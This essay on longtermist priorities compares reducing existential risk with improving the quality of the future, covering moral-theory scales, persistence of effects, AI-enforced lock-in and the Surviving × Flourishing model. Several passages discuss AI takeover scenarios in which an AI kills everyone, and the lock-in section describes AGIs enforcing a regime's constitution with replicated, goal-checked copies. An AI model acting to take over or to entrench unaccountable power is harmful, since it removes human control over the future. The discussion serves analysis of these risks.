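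MacAskill and Assadi point out an exception to this argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that futures are all-or-nothing, worth either 0 or 1,000 units with equal probability, and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit. Every future in the second group is worth less than 0.001 of the best possible future. Overall, then, there is a 75% chance of a future near the bottom of the scale and a 25% chance of one at the top. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, someone who only half believes it should still plan as though it were true.

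Someone might think that more would be at stake if societies converged, because they would fail to converge only if there were no moral facts, and without moral facts nothing would matter as much. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first claim, because people can ignore moral facts or avoid learning them. The reader who raised the objection about many groups rejected the second. Some philosophers think moral claims express our attitudes rather than describe facts, but still hold that we ought to help the poor, and would have to even if our attitudes were different. It is hard to see why less would be at stake on their view.

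A ceiling on value gives no better reason, since it is hard to see how limiting how good things can get would make the best futures better. The stakes might be higher if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, but that depends on how we compare moral theories.

### Putting moral theories on one scale

Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. On the moderate theory, the best use of resources is 10 times as good as an ordinary use, and on the extreme theory it is 1,000 times as good. You can't tell from these ratios whether the best use is worth more on the extreme theory or ordinary uses are worth less. If the best use has a value of 1 on both theories, an ordinary use is worth 0.1 on one and 0.001 on the other, or about 0.05 on average. If an ordinary use has a value of 1 on both, the best use is worth 10 on one and 1,000 on the other, or 505 on average, so an ordinary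 use is worth about 0.002 times as much as the best. A future of ordinary happy lives could therefore be worth about a twentieth of the best future or about a five-hundredth, depending on which value is the same on both theories.

MacAskill and Assadi list five ways to set a common scale. Theories could agree on:

- the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes
- the gap between the best possible outcome and one with no value
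- the gap between the worst possible outcome and one with no value
- the variance of value across outcomes, a measure of how widely they are spread
- the gap between two particular outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one extra stubbed toe.

Only the last two methods imply that the very best outcomes are better if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Philosophers have not agreed on a method, and some doubt that these comparisons mean anything.

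An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much depends on the choice. They give three utilitarian views a probability of one third each. On the first, value has no limit in either direction, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. The second view limits both goodness and badness, the third limits only goodness, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future on both. The worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good on the first two views, and 10,000 times as bad on the third. They calculate the first row of the table below, and the other rows follow from the same numbers.

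| The gap on which all three views agree | Value of common-sense utopia, if the best feasible future is 1 |
|---|---|
| Extinction to the best feasible future | 0.53 |
| Extinction to the worst feasible future | 0.40 |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.0003 |

So common-sense utopia is mostly great, somewhat short of that, or almost worthless, and nothing has changed except the scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think scales that depend on the best or worst feasible future are implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unlimited view, the best feasible future is therefore over a billion times better than it had seemed. If that future must still have a value of 1, every ordinary good now counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. It seems absurd that a discovery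 about distant galaxies would make the unlimited view lose nearly all its influence over everyday decisions.

That is a reason to prefer a scale that depends on outcomes of a known size. But on such a scale, extreme theories can dominate the expected value. Suppose all theories agree on the value of ordinary uses, and each theory in the table below is a tenth as likely as the one above it.

| How many times better the best use is | Probability of the theory | Contribution to the average |
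|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 million | 0.09% | 9,000 |

Each theory adds ten times as much to the average as the one before, so the average grows without limit as the list goes on. To prevent this, each would have to be more than 100 times less likely than the one before, and MacAskill and Assadi see no good reason to be that confident about something we understand so poorly. They compare the result to the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles each time a coin lands tails, and the expected prize is infinite. Anyone using such a scale would let their decisions depend on theories they considered almost certainly false. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that these scales give too much weight to extreme views.

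The objection is serious but not decisive, because a similar problem may arise even for someone certain of one moral theory. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, discusses the Pasadena game, in which a player gains 2 units of value with probability 1/2, loses 2 with probability 1/4, gains 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which can add up to any number if the terms are reordered. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any future with even a tiny chance of containing it.

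Wilkinson is not sure that this chance is above zero, but he argues separately that our evidence about the far future leads to the same kind of problem. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that could still rank our options. If longtermists need such an extension anyway, an undefined average is not enough to rule out a scale, although following theories that are almost certainly false remains a serious drawback.

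Dichotomy would fail even if we gave the most extreme theories decisive weight, and so treated one use of resources as ten million times better than ordinary ones. If several groups divide the resources and one of them puts its 30% to that use, the future is still worth about 0.3.

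## Would an improvement last?

Dividing resources among groups with different aims determines the value of the future only if the groups keep both their shares and their aims. Civilisation might continue for millions of years after the division. If borders, laws and values keep changing throughout, any gains for better values this century may be lost before most of the future has happened.

Many people who accept that futures vary in value by degree still put preventing extinction first, because other improvements may not last. One reader of Beckstead's 2013 essay argued online that our descendants will be able to change anything they dislike about their society, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. The reader thought reforms of the American political system would matter as little in 5,000 years as the quarrels of Old Kingdom Egypt matter now. The reader also said that the Minoans apparently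 lived well by the standards of 3,500 years ago, and asked what predictable effect this has had on us.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism. It would be a reason to concentrate on extinction even if Dichotomy is false, because it concerns what we can permanently change rather than how the likely futures are distributed in value.

### Survival without Maxipok

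Persistence scepticism doesn't support Maxipok, under which we should also prevent permanent disasters that humanity survives. If nothing except extinction has permanent effects, no such disasters exist, because even a worldwide tyranny would eventually fall. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a consistent sceptic should follow a narrower principle, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that civilisation originating with humans survives.

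The two principles differ most over AI. Suppose an AI system kills everyone and then builds a growing civilisation that contains almost nothing of value. This is an existential catastrophe under Maxipok but not a failure under Max-PS, because humans made the AI and so its civilisation originated with them. A follower of Max-PS would therefore have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ord ranked this problem as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

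Most people who fear an AI takeover think that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours and stay worse, so they already believe that an event this century could settle how good the future will be. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks why someone who can make that judgement should have no view about whether lasting American dominance would be better or worse than lasting Chinese dominance. A sceptic could answer that human societies are much more like one another than like anything an AI would build. MacAskill agrees this may be true, but thinks futures under human control would still differ greatly in value.

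The effects of human extinction may also be less permanent than they seem. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, our region stays empty in only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody took our place. Anyone defending the full value has to claim that the replacements would do worse than we would, which is another long-range prediction about quality.

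These probabilities are guesses, especially the one about aliens. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

### A yearly chance of reversal

Tarsney mainly asks whether our effects on the far future last long enough to outweigh the good we could do now. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state that then persists, such as the existence of civilisation or constitutional protection for some right. Such an attempt stops making a difference if the better state ends, or once the world would by then have reached it anyway. For example, a campaign for a law against cruelty stops making a difference when a later parliament repeals the law, or from the date when parliament would have passed it without the campaign.

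Suppose a campaign gets a law passed. Each year, there is a 0.1% chance that the law is repealed and a 0.5% chance that it would have passed by then without the campaign. The campaign's effect then has about a 0.6% chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 167 years on average (1/0.006). Making repeal impossible would raise the average only to 200 years.

If an improvement has a constant yearly chance r of being reversed, it lasts 1/r years on average, and the probability that it remains after t years is about e^(−rt). At 0.1% a year, the average is 1,000 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, an improvement needs a yearly chance of reversal below about 1 in 1.4 million.

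Tarsney applies this to a philanthropist with $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate how much, he assumes that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. A proportional share for $1 million is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The expected value of the second option is

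p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is that change in probability, V(t) is how much better it is at time t for civilisation to exist than not, and r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference. The integral runs from a thousand years hence until civilisation can no longer continue.

In one version of the model, humanity never leaves the solar system and V(t) stays constant. In the other, people settle stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so V(t) grows roughly with the cube of time until they fill the galaxy. The table shows the value of the spending on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the spending on public health.

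| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 47 million |

Reducing existential risk comes out ahead if the annual chance that its effect ends is below about 1 in 7,400 with space settlement, or about 1 in 83 million without it. The values in the settlement column rise so steeply because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is proportional to 1/r⁴, so while the expansion is still within the galaxy, an effect ten times less likely to end each year is worth about 10,000 times as much.

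Tarsney chose most of his other assumptions to be unfavourable to the long-term option, and allowing for uncertainty helps it a great deal. Suppose settlement has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, if it does happen, there is another 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one in a million or less. Reducing existential risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million combination of circumstances, and the money has only a tiny chance of making any difference even then. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we are willing to rely on such small probabilities, which he is uneasy about doing.

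His example is survival, and he suspects that reforms of institutions or values would do worse. People can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if we fail now. Suppose the yearly rate is 1 in 100,000 for survival and 1 in 10,000 for a reform that is otherwise just as valuable and achievable. By the settlement column, survival is worth 10,000 times as much. This is a better argument for putting extinction first than the claim that everything else fades, because it requires only a difference in rates. It also applies a rate to survival, as it should, since a civilisation that escapes extinction this century can still die out in the next.

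### Does constant change erase an effect?

The comparison with ancient Egypt relies on the fact that societies keep changing, but change alone doesn't erase an effect. Tarsney imagines a society whose values get better or worse one step at a time, with each direction equally likely. A campaign that moves the society from +2 to +3 permanently raises its expected position by one step, even though nobody can predict where it will be in a million years.

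The effect fades if something pulls society back towards a norm. If 1% of any departure from the norm disappears each year, less than 1% of the campaign's gain remains after 500 years. The effect also fades if there are limits to how good or bad values can get, because a society that drifts randomly between those limits will eventually be equally likely to be anywhere between them, wherever it started. Most customs and laws are probably subject to such a pull or such limits. A sceptic should therefore explain what causes the pull or sets the limits, and why it will continue to do so.

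The reversal rate might also change. Suppose a reform has a 99% chance of facing a 0.1% risk of reversal every year and a 1% chance of becoming permanent. If civilisation lasts a billion years, the reform's expected duration is about 10 million years, nearly all of which comes from the 1% chance of permanence. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the reversal rate could fall almost to zero for anything important. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

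### Shares, constitutions and standards

In the online discussion of his 2013 essay, Beckstead gave three examples of flaws that might never go away. An early spacefaring society might distribute resources in proportion to wealth, leaving people who would use them well with a small share. A constitution might favour some classes of people over others and require too large a majority for reformers ever to amend it. Or people might keep an inferior technical standard because switching would cost too much, as Americans have kept their customary units of measurement. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that base-ten arithmetic, or even the Windows operating system, could conceivably last for trillions of years.

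Standards are the weakest example. If civilisation will last another million years, replacing a standard that wastes 0.01% of output would save 100 years' worth of output. Switching would be worthwhile even if it used up 50 years' worth, so people would probably switch unless they cared little about their distant descendants or could not agree to switch together. Beckstead himself expected standards to make only an extremely small difference. He also conceded that people with good values would find and repair most flaws in their civilisation.

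Unequal shares and rigid constitutions are harder to repair because some people benefit from them. The reader who mentioned Egypt accepted that a tyranny with unbeatable weapons might last forever, but counted it as an existential catastrophe, which Maxipok already covers. Beckstead replied that smaller permanent losses do not count as existential catastrophes. An unfair constitution, for example, might waste only a tenth of humanity's potential.

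His examples don't explain what would keep an unfair constitution in force for a million years, when every past regime has fallen or changed.

### Institutions that AI enforces

Most answers to that question involve AI. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of societies staying stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. A later report, *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that societies could stay stable for that long, and MacAskill builds on it.

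Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution for ever. In MacAskill's account, it would take four steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Put this AGI in charge of the country, or make every police and military robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
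4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals after everything they have learned.

Rulers have never been able to do this, because they died, could not fully control what their successors wanted, and relied on officials who might reinterpret their instructions. MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could check that the other's military AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

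Other technologies could have similar effects. A ruler who did not age could stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and giving every post in the Politburo, police and army to a copy of himself. A regime that designed its citizens could make them approve of it, and would then not need to watch them. Individuals might also make their own beliefs permanent, as a religious zealot might by choosing to become incapable of doubt. Some of the usual causes of upheaval could also disappear. A world with one government would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had invented everything it could would face no more shocks from new technology.

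Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Only 27 terms, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than a billion years, but the government must survive every one. With a 90% chance of surviving each term, it has about a 6% chance of surviving all 27. If its chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each term, it has about an 81% chance of surviving them all. Short-lived power becomes permanent only if rulers get better at keeping it, and MacAskill argues that AI would help them do so.

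So a change could also last even if it isn't permanent when people make it. If a reform has a 1% chance of reversal each year, it has about a 61% chance of surviving for 50 years, and after that an AI-enforced constitution might preserve it. MacAskill thinks even some of the American founders' values could last this way, if the United States were first to develop superintelligence and built those values into the institutions that followed.

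### Star systems that nobody can seize

Space could be divided permanently without a world government, as long as star systems are much easier to defend than to take. MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons to expect this. Stars are very far apart, an attacker would find it hard to hit particular targets across light years, and defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything worth taking. If this is right, whoever first occupies a system can keep it even against a much richer enemy.

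The rules for first dividing up star systems would then matter for as long as civilisation lasted. A first-come rule would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Later owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AGI, because the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

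Nobody knows whether defence would have this advantage. Castles protected their owners only until artillery improved, and fast attacks give little warning. A weapon that travelled ten light years at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days after the light from its launch. Secure borders also wouldn't stop the people within them from changing their values. If they did so as often as nations have in the past, a group that began with 60% of space would still hold it a million years later, but might use it for purposes its founders would have hated. For values to last as long as borders, each territory would need something like an AI-enforced constitution.

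### What could break a lock-in

Checking an AGI against its original version would guard against gradual changes in its goals, but it would not settle cases that the goals never covered. Suppose a constitution protects "persons" and was written with only human beings in mind. Centuries later, some citizens have merged their minds, others run as thousands of copies, and a new science of consciousness divides minds into kinds that its drafters did not know of. Someone can reload the original AGI and ask it who counts as a person, but they must first explain the new concepts to it, and the explanation may influence the answer. New evidence can also change what an AGI does, even when its goal is fixed and unambiguous. An AGI with the goal of making citizens healthy would reverse its policies if it learned that they were making people ill.

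In these cases, policies could change a great deal while the goal stayed the same, which is compatible with lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply, which can happen even if the details keep changing. For example, a constitution could rule out any return to democracy while leaving open which minds count as persons. A regime that feared new ideas could also ban the research that produces them, if it had no rivals who might overtake it.

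An improvement could also be lost by chance. Over a billion years, even an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year should happen about a thousand times. Extra safeguards help only if they fail independently. Suppose five AI systems guard a constitution, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and the constitution falls only if all five fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, this would happen about once in 10¹⁵ years. But if the systems are exact copies, they share the same flaws. If each year also brings a one-in-a-million chance of a situation that makes every copy fail, the constitution will last about a million years on average, and adding more copies would not help.

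A million-year lock-in would last about 200 times as long as recorded history, but it would take up only about 0.1% of a billion-year future. If people were then free to start again, only that share of the future would be lost. The loss could be far larger, and permanent, if during the lock-in its rulers divided up space, destroyed resources or created beings that nobody could later change.

### Lasting effects and foreseeable ones

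Even a permanent effect gives us no reason to act unless we can tell whether it is good or bad. MacAskill sets three conditions an effect must meet to overcome the washing-out objection: it could easily not have happened, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future.

There is little historical evidence that the last condition can be met. The reader who raised the objection asked whether the theology of Peter Abelard, a bold twelfth-century thinker, has influenced modern values in any way that someone in his time could have predicted. Abelard may have had a lasting influence, but it could not have guided him if he couldn't foresee it. Tarsney adds that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and that there are hardly any examples of people who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few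 centuries later. The American founders are easy to pick out as an exception in hindsight, but France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and most of the people who wrote them presumably also hoped their work would last.

The expected value of a permanent change depends heavily on how likely it is to be an improvement. Suppose an action will permanently make the future either 5% better or 5% worse. If the chance that it makes the future better is 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 5% = 1% of the future's value. At 51% the gain falls to 0.1%, and at 50% it is zero, however long the effect lasts.

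MacAskill estimates that the variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, much about the future will soon be settled, but we may still not know which actions would settle it well. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review posted on the EA Forum, raises the possibility of events that would largely determine the future in unknown ways. The reviewer expects many of MacAskill's proposed projects to have little or no effect, but thinks that on average they would improve the future if lasting change becomes possible this century.

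Someone who thinks that only survival lasts has to show that the yearly chance of reversal will stay well above zero for every other important feature of society, even with AI that can copy itself and people who don't have to die. The fall of past empires isn't good evidence of that, because their rulers were mortal and had no such AI. But those who want to improve quality have more to prove about any particular project. They have to show a reasonable chance that the feature will become permanent, that their improvement will survive until then, and that it really is an improvement.

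Suppose a campaign changes something that could make the future 5% better or worse. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that an AI-enforced order will lock in that feature in 50 years, a 61% chance that the change will survive until then, and a 60% chance that it is for the better. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.61 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.12% of the future's value. The numbers are invented, and a real campaign might well change nothing, but the example shows that an improvement can be worth a lot in expectation even when it will probably fade.

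MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, which makes a 20% chance for one feature seem less excessive, though they give no calculation. Whether the effect would be good or bad is easier to judge in some cases than in others. MacAskill expects a global dictatorship to be bad because people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. It is much harder to say whether the future would be better if governments auctioned the stars or let the first arrivals keep them.

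## Comparing gains from survival with gains from quality

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a campaign that adds 0.12% to the future's expected value by improving its quality is worth about as much as raising that chance to 80.1%. To compare the two kinds of work, we need a way to convert gains in quality into gains in survival.

### The two-factor model

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

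expected value = Surviving × Flourishing.

Surviving (S) is the probability that we avoid a nearly worthless future this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we do. These two factors correspond to P and K in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

Forethought's supplement *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives the formula. It first divides possible futures by whether humanity survives until 2100, and drops those in which it doesn't, because they are worth about zero. It then divides the rest by whether civilisation survives the following billion years or so, and drops those in which it dies out early, because they contain so little of the possible value. That leaves three factors to multiply: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later ones, and the value of the future if both happen. Forethought assumes that we can't affect the second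 factor, so that factor multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, and leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08. Perfect survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the risk of catastrophe entirely.

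In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)], which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Forethought considers the whole range from the first row to the last reasonable, and settles on a ratio of around 100. MacAskill adds that people who give some probability to the extreme ratios may have an expected ratio well above their median guess. But averaging the ratios would be misleading. Suppose the second and fourth rows are equally likely to be right. The average of their ratios is about 4,900, but the average gain is 0.85 from perfect flourishing and 0.01 from perfect survival, a ratio of only about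 85. The fourth row has little influence on this figure because, if it is right, there is almost nothing to gain from survival work.

### Room for improvement and gains from effort

The figure of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody expects to achieve either. For small changes, written ΔS and ΔF, the gain in expected value is approximately

F × ΔS + S × ΔF.

The two parts are equal when ΔS/S = ΔF/F, so small increases in the two factors are worth the same when they are the same percentage. If $100 million could raise Surviving from 0.8 to 0.801, an increase of 0.125%, the same money spent on quality would have to raise Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.100125 to do as much good.

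The unit of progress therefore affects how much larger the gains from quality look. The table uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 throughout.

| Change made to each factor | Gain through Surviving | Gain through Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close 1% of its distance from 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| Add one percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| Raise it by 1% of its present level | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |

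Forethought prefers the first measure, which it takes from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Any of the three works if we measure difficulty in the same unit as the gains. Closing 1% of the distance adds 0.9 percentage points to Flourishing but only 0.2 to Surviving, so someone who uses the ratio of 36 must ask whether adding 0.9 points to Flourishing is as easy as adding 0.2 to Surviving. If they instead ask whether one percentage point of each is equally hard to add, they count the larger distance twice and exaggerate the case for quality by a factor of 4.5. With S at 0.95 and F at 0.05, the same mistake exaggerates it by a factor of 19.

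### Where the estimates come from

Published estimates of the danger this century differ partly because they measure different things. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) lists three of the higher ones. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapse. We can't subtract his figure from 1 to get Surviving, because survivors might recover.

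Forecasters have given lower estimates. Users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction this century at about 4%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at about 1% in a survey. These figures leave out worthless futures that don't involve extinction, so the chance of failing to survive in MacAskill's sense should be higher.

Ord's figure is one person's judgement after studying the risks. The conference figure comes from people who had chosen to attend a meeting about catastrophes. The superforecasters have proved their skill only on questions that were settled within a few years. No group has, or could have, a track record of predicting extinction.

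One reader thought the series assumed a risk of catastrophe below 10%, and objected that this was far too optimistic because the people who have worked longest on AI safety tend to be the most pessimistic. The reader accepted that people who fear AI are also more likely to enter the field. MacAskill replied that his illustration uses a risk of 20%, and that if Flourishing is 0.1 or less, quality offers more room for improvement as long as the risk is below 90%. The reader then largely agreed. MacAskill's claim follows from the formula, but quality's advantage shrinks quickly as the risk rises. The ratio falls from 36 to 2.25 when S is 0.2 instead of 0.8.

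The estimates of Flourishing are even less well supported. According to Forethought, MacAskill moved from under 1% in *What We Owe the Future* to closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then down slightly to 5–10% after studying them further. With S at 0.8, the ratio of the gains is 396 if Flourishing is 1%, 76 if it is 5%, and 36 if it is 10%. So one person's response to abstract arguments made the apparent advantage of quality about ten times smaller.

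The number also depends on how we compare moral theories. Even someone who was sure that every surviving future would be a common-sense utopia could value it at anything from 0.53 to 0.0003, depending on which outcomes they assumed the theories valued equally. With S at 0.8, the ratio is about 3.5 if the value is 0.53 and over 13,000 if it is 0.0003. Quality has more room for improvement than survival in both cases, but we could not settle how much more by better forecasting what people will do.

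### How neglected is each problem?

A dollar usually achieves more where people have spent less. Suppose every doubling of spending on a problem brings the same amount of progress. If two problems are equally large and difficult but one receives a hundredth as much money, an extra dollar there does 100 times as much good.

Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving, counting money and labour and adjusting for their quality. Its main reason is that people already want to survive. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person, and well over $1 trillion in total. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but it expects people to act more on their desire to survive as the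 dangers become obvious.

According to the paper, there is no similar desire to put distant star systems to their best use, or to somewhat improve the future an AI would create if it killed everyone. Few people work on such questions, even among longtermists who expect AI to transform the world soon.

Many people already work against some threats to the quality of the future, such as dictatorship. Forethought answers that very few of them work on military coups carried out with AI, and that we should compare the most promising parts of each field instead of the averages. That is reasonable, but some survival work is neglected too. The trillion-dollar figure also measures what people might be willing to spend, but the value of a dollar today depends on what they do spend, now and later. Forethought calls its range a rough guess.

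Forethought estimates that the difference in scale is around 100 times in favour of quality. It thinks quality is also more neglected, but that the likely greater difficulty of the work roughly cancels this out. Taken literally, these estimates make work on quality about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill isn't confident that quality should take priority. This caution seems right, because the estimates are guesses. Those for neglect and difficulty may also overlap, since the public indifference that leaves a problem neglected can make it hard to solve.

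### What a saved world is worth

So far, survival work has saved a future of average quality. Forethought gives two reasons to expect less.

The first is that aliens might use the resources if we didn't. Suppose they would take half of what we would have used, on average, and use it as well as we would. Suppose also that, if we survive and meet them, we divide whatever both sides want evenly. A quarter of what we achieve then only replaces what the aliens would have achieved without us. A surviving future worth 0.1 is therefore only 0.075 better than extinction, and the gain from perfect survival falls from 0.02 to 0.015. Perfect flourishing still adds 0.72, because the aliens lose the same amount whether we use our share well or badly. The ratio of the gain from flourishing to the gain from survival rises from 36 to 48.

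The second point is about which worlds need saving. Forethought imagines a case in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and we can't tell which.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Value of the future if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 0.19 |
| Badly run world | 38% | 0.01 |

The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.1, as in MacAskill's illustration. But if a project prevents a catastrophe, there is a 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. The future it saves is worth (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.19) = 0.019 on average, about a fifth of 0.1. Removing all the risk therefore adds only 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

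This example assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. But a safety plan that depends on competent governments may work much better in the well-run world. If the plan removes ten times as large a share of the risk there, the average saved future is worth about 0.072, and most of the discount disappears.

Forethought also gives a reason why preventing an AI takeover might tend to save unusually valuable futures. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computation could achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with the same computers. Forethought thinks the opposing badly-run-world argument is stronger, but accepts that this is debatable.

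### When one event settles both factors

AI is the clearest case in which Surviving and Flourishing may not be separate. The reader who objected to risk estimates below 10% also expected that if people learn to make AI do what they intend, they will probably get a nearly ideal future, and that otherwise everyone will die. On that view, F might be 0.9 and S 0.5. Perfect survival would then add 0.45, nine times the 0.05 that perfect flourishing would add. The model works with these numbers, which describe the all-or-nothing picture, but it provides no evidence for or against that picture.

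A project can also affect both factors at once. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, suppose a safety measure raises Surviving by one percentage point but also concentrates power. If that lowers Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.0988, the harm cancels the benefit. A side effect of about an eighth of a percentage point, which is too small to measure, could therefore decide whether the measure is worth taking. Side effects can also be good. A treaty that prevented a war might improve later cooperation enough to raise Flourishing by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

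The boundary between survival and quality causes a further problem. Under Forethought's definition, humanity fails to survive if something makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero, even if people are still alive. A worthless AI civilisation therefore counts as a failure to survive, but one worth 0.002 counts as survival with very low quality.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 15% chance of an AI takeover and an 80% chance of a future worth 0.1. If the takeover leads to a future worth 0.0005, it does not count as survival, so S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and the ratio is 36. If it leads to a future worth 0.002, it does count as survival, so S rises to 0.95, F falls to 0.085 and the ratio rises to about 206. The future's expected value has hardly changed, and preventing the takeover is still worth nearly as much, but it now counts as improving quality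 instead of survival.

MacAskill acknowledges that the boundary gives unintuitive results, because some AI takeovers and human coups fall on one side and some on the other. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but thought that line would be even blurrier.

People disagree about which work improves our chances of survival and which improves the quality of the future. In the EA Forum's *discussion thread existential choices debate week* (2025), one participant thought that work on AI risk was almost entirely about raising the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. The debate had defined extinction as the loss of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI civilisation counted as survival. By that definition, much of what people usually call existential risk reduction is work on quality, so finding that gains from quality are much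 larger than gains from survival would not be a reason to move money away from AI safety.

### If the future might be bad

The supplement assumes that Flourishing is positive. If it isn't, survival work loses value or does harm, while an improvement in quality is worth as much as before. The table keeps S at 0.8.

| Flourishing | Gain from one more point of Surviving | Gain from one more point of Flourishing |
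|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| −0.05 | −0.0005 | 0.008 |

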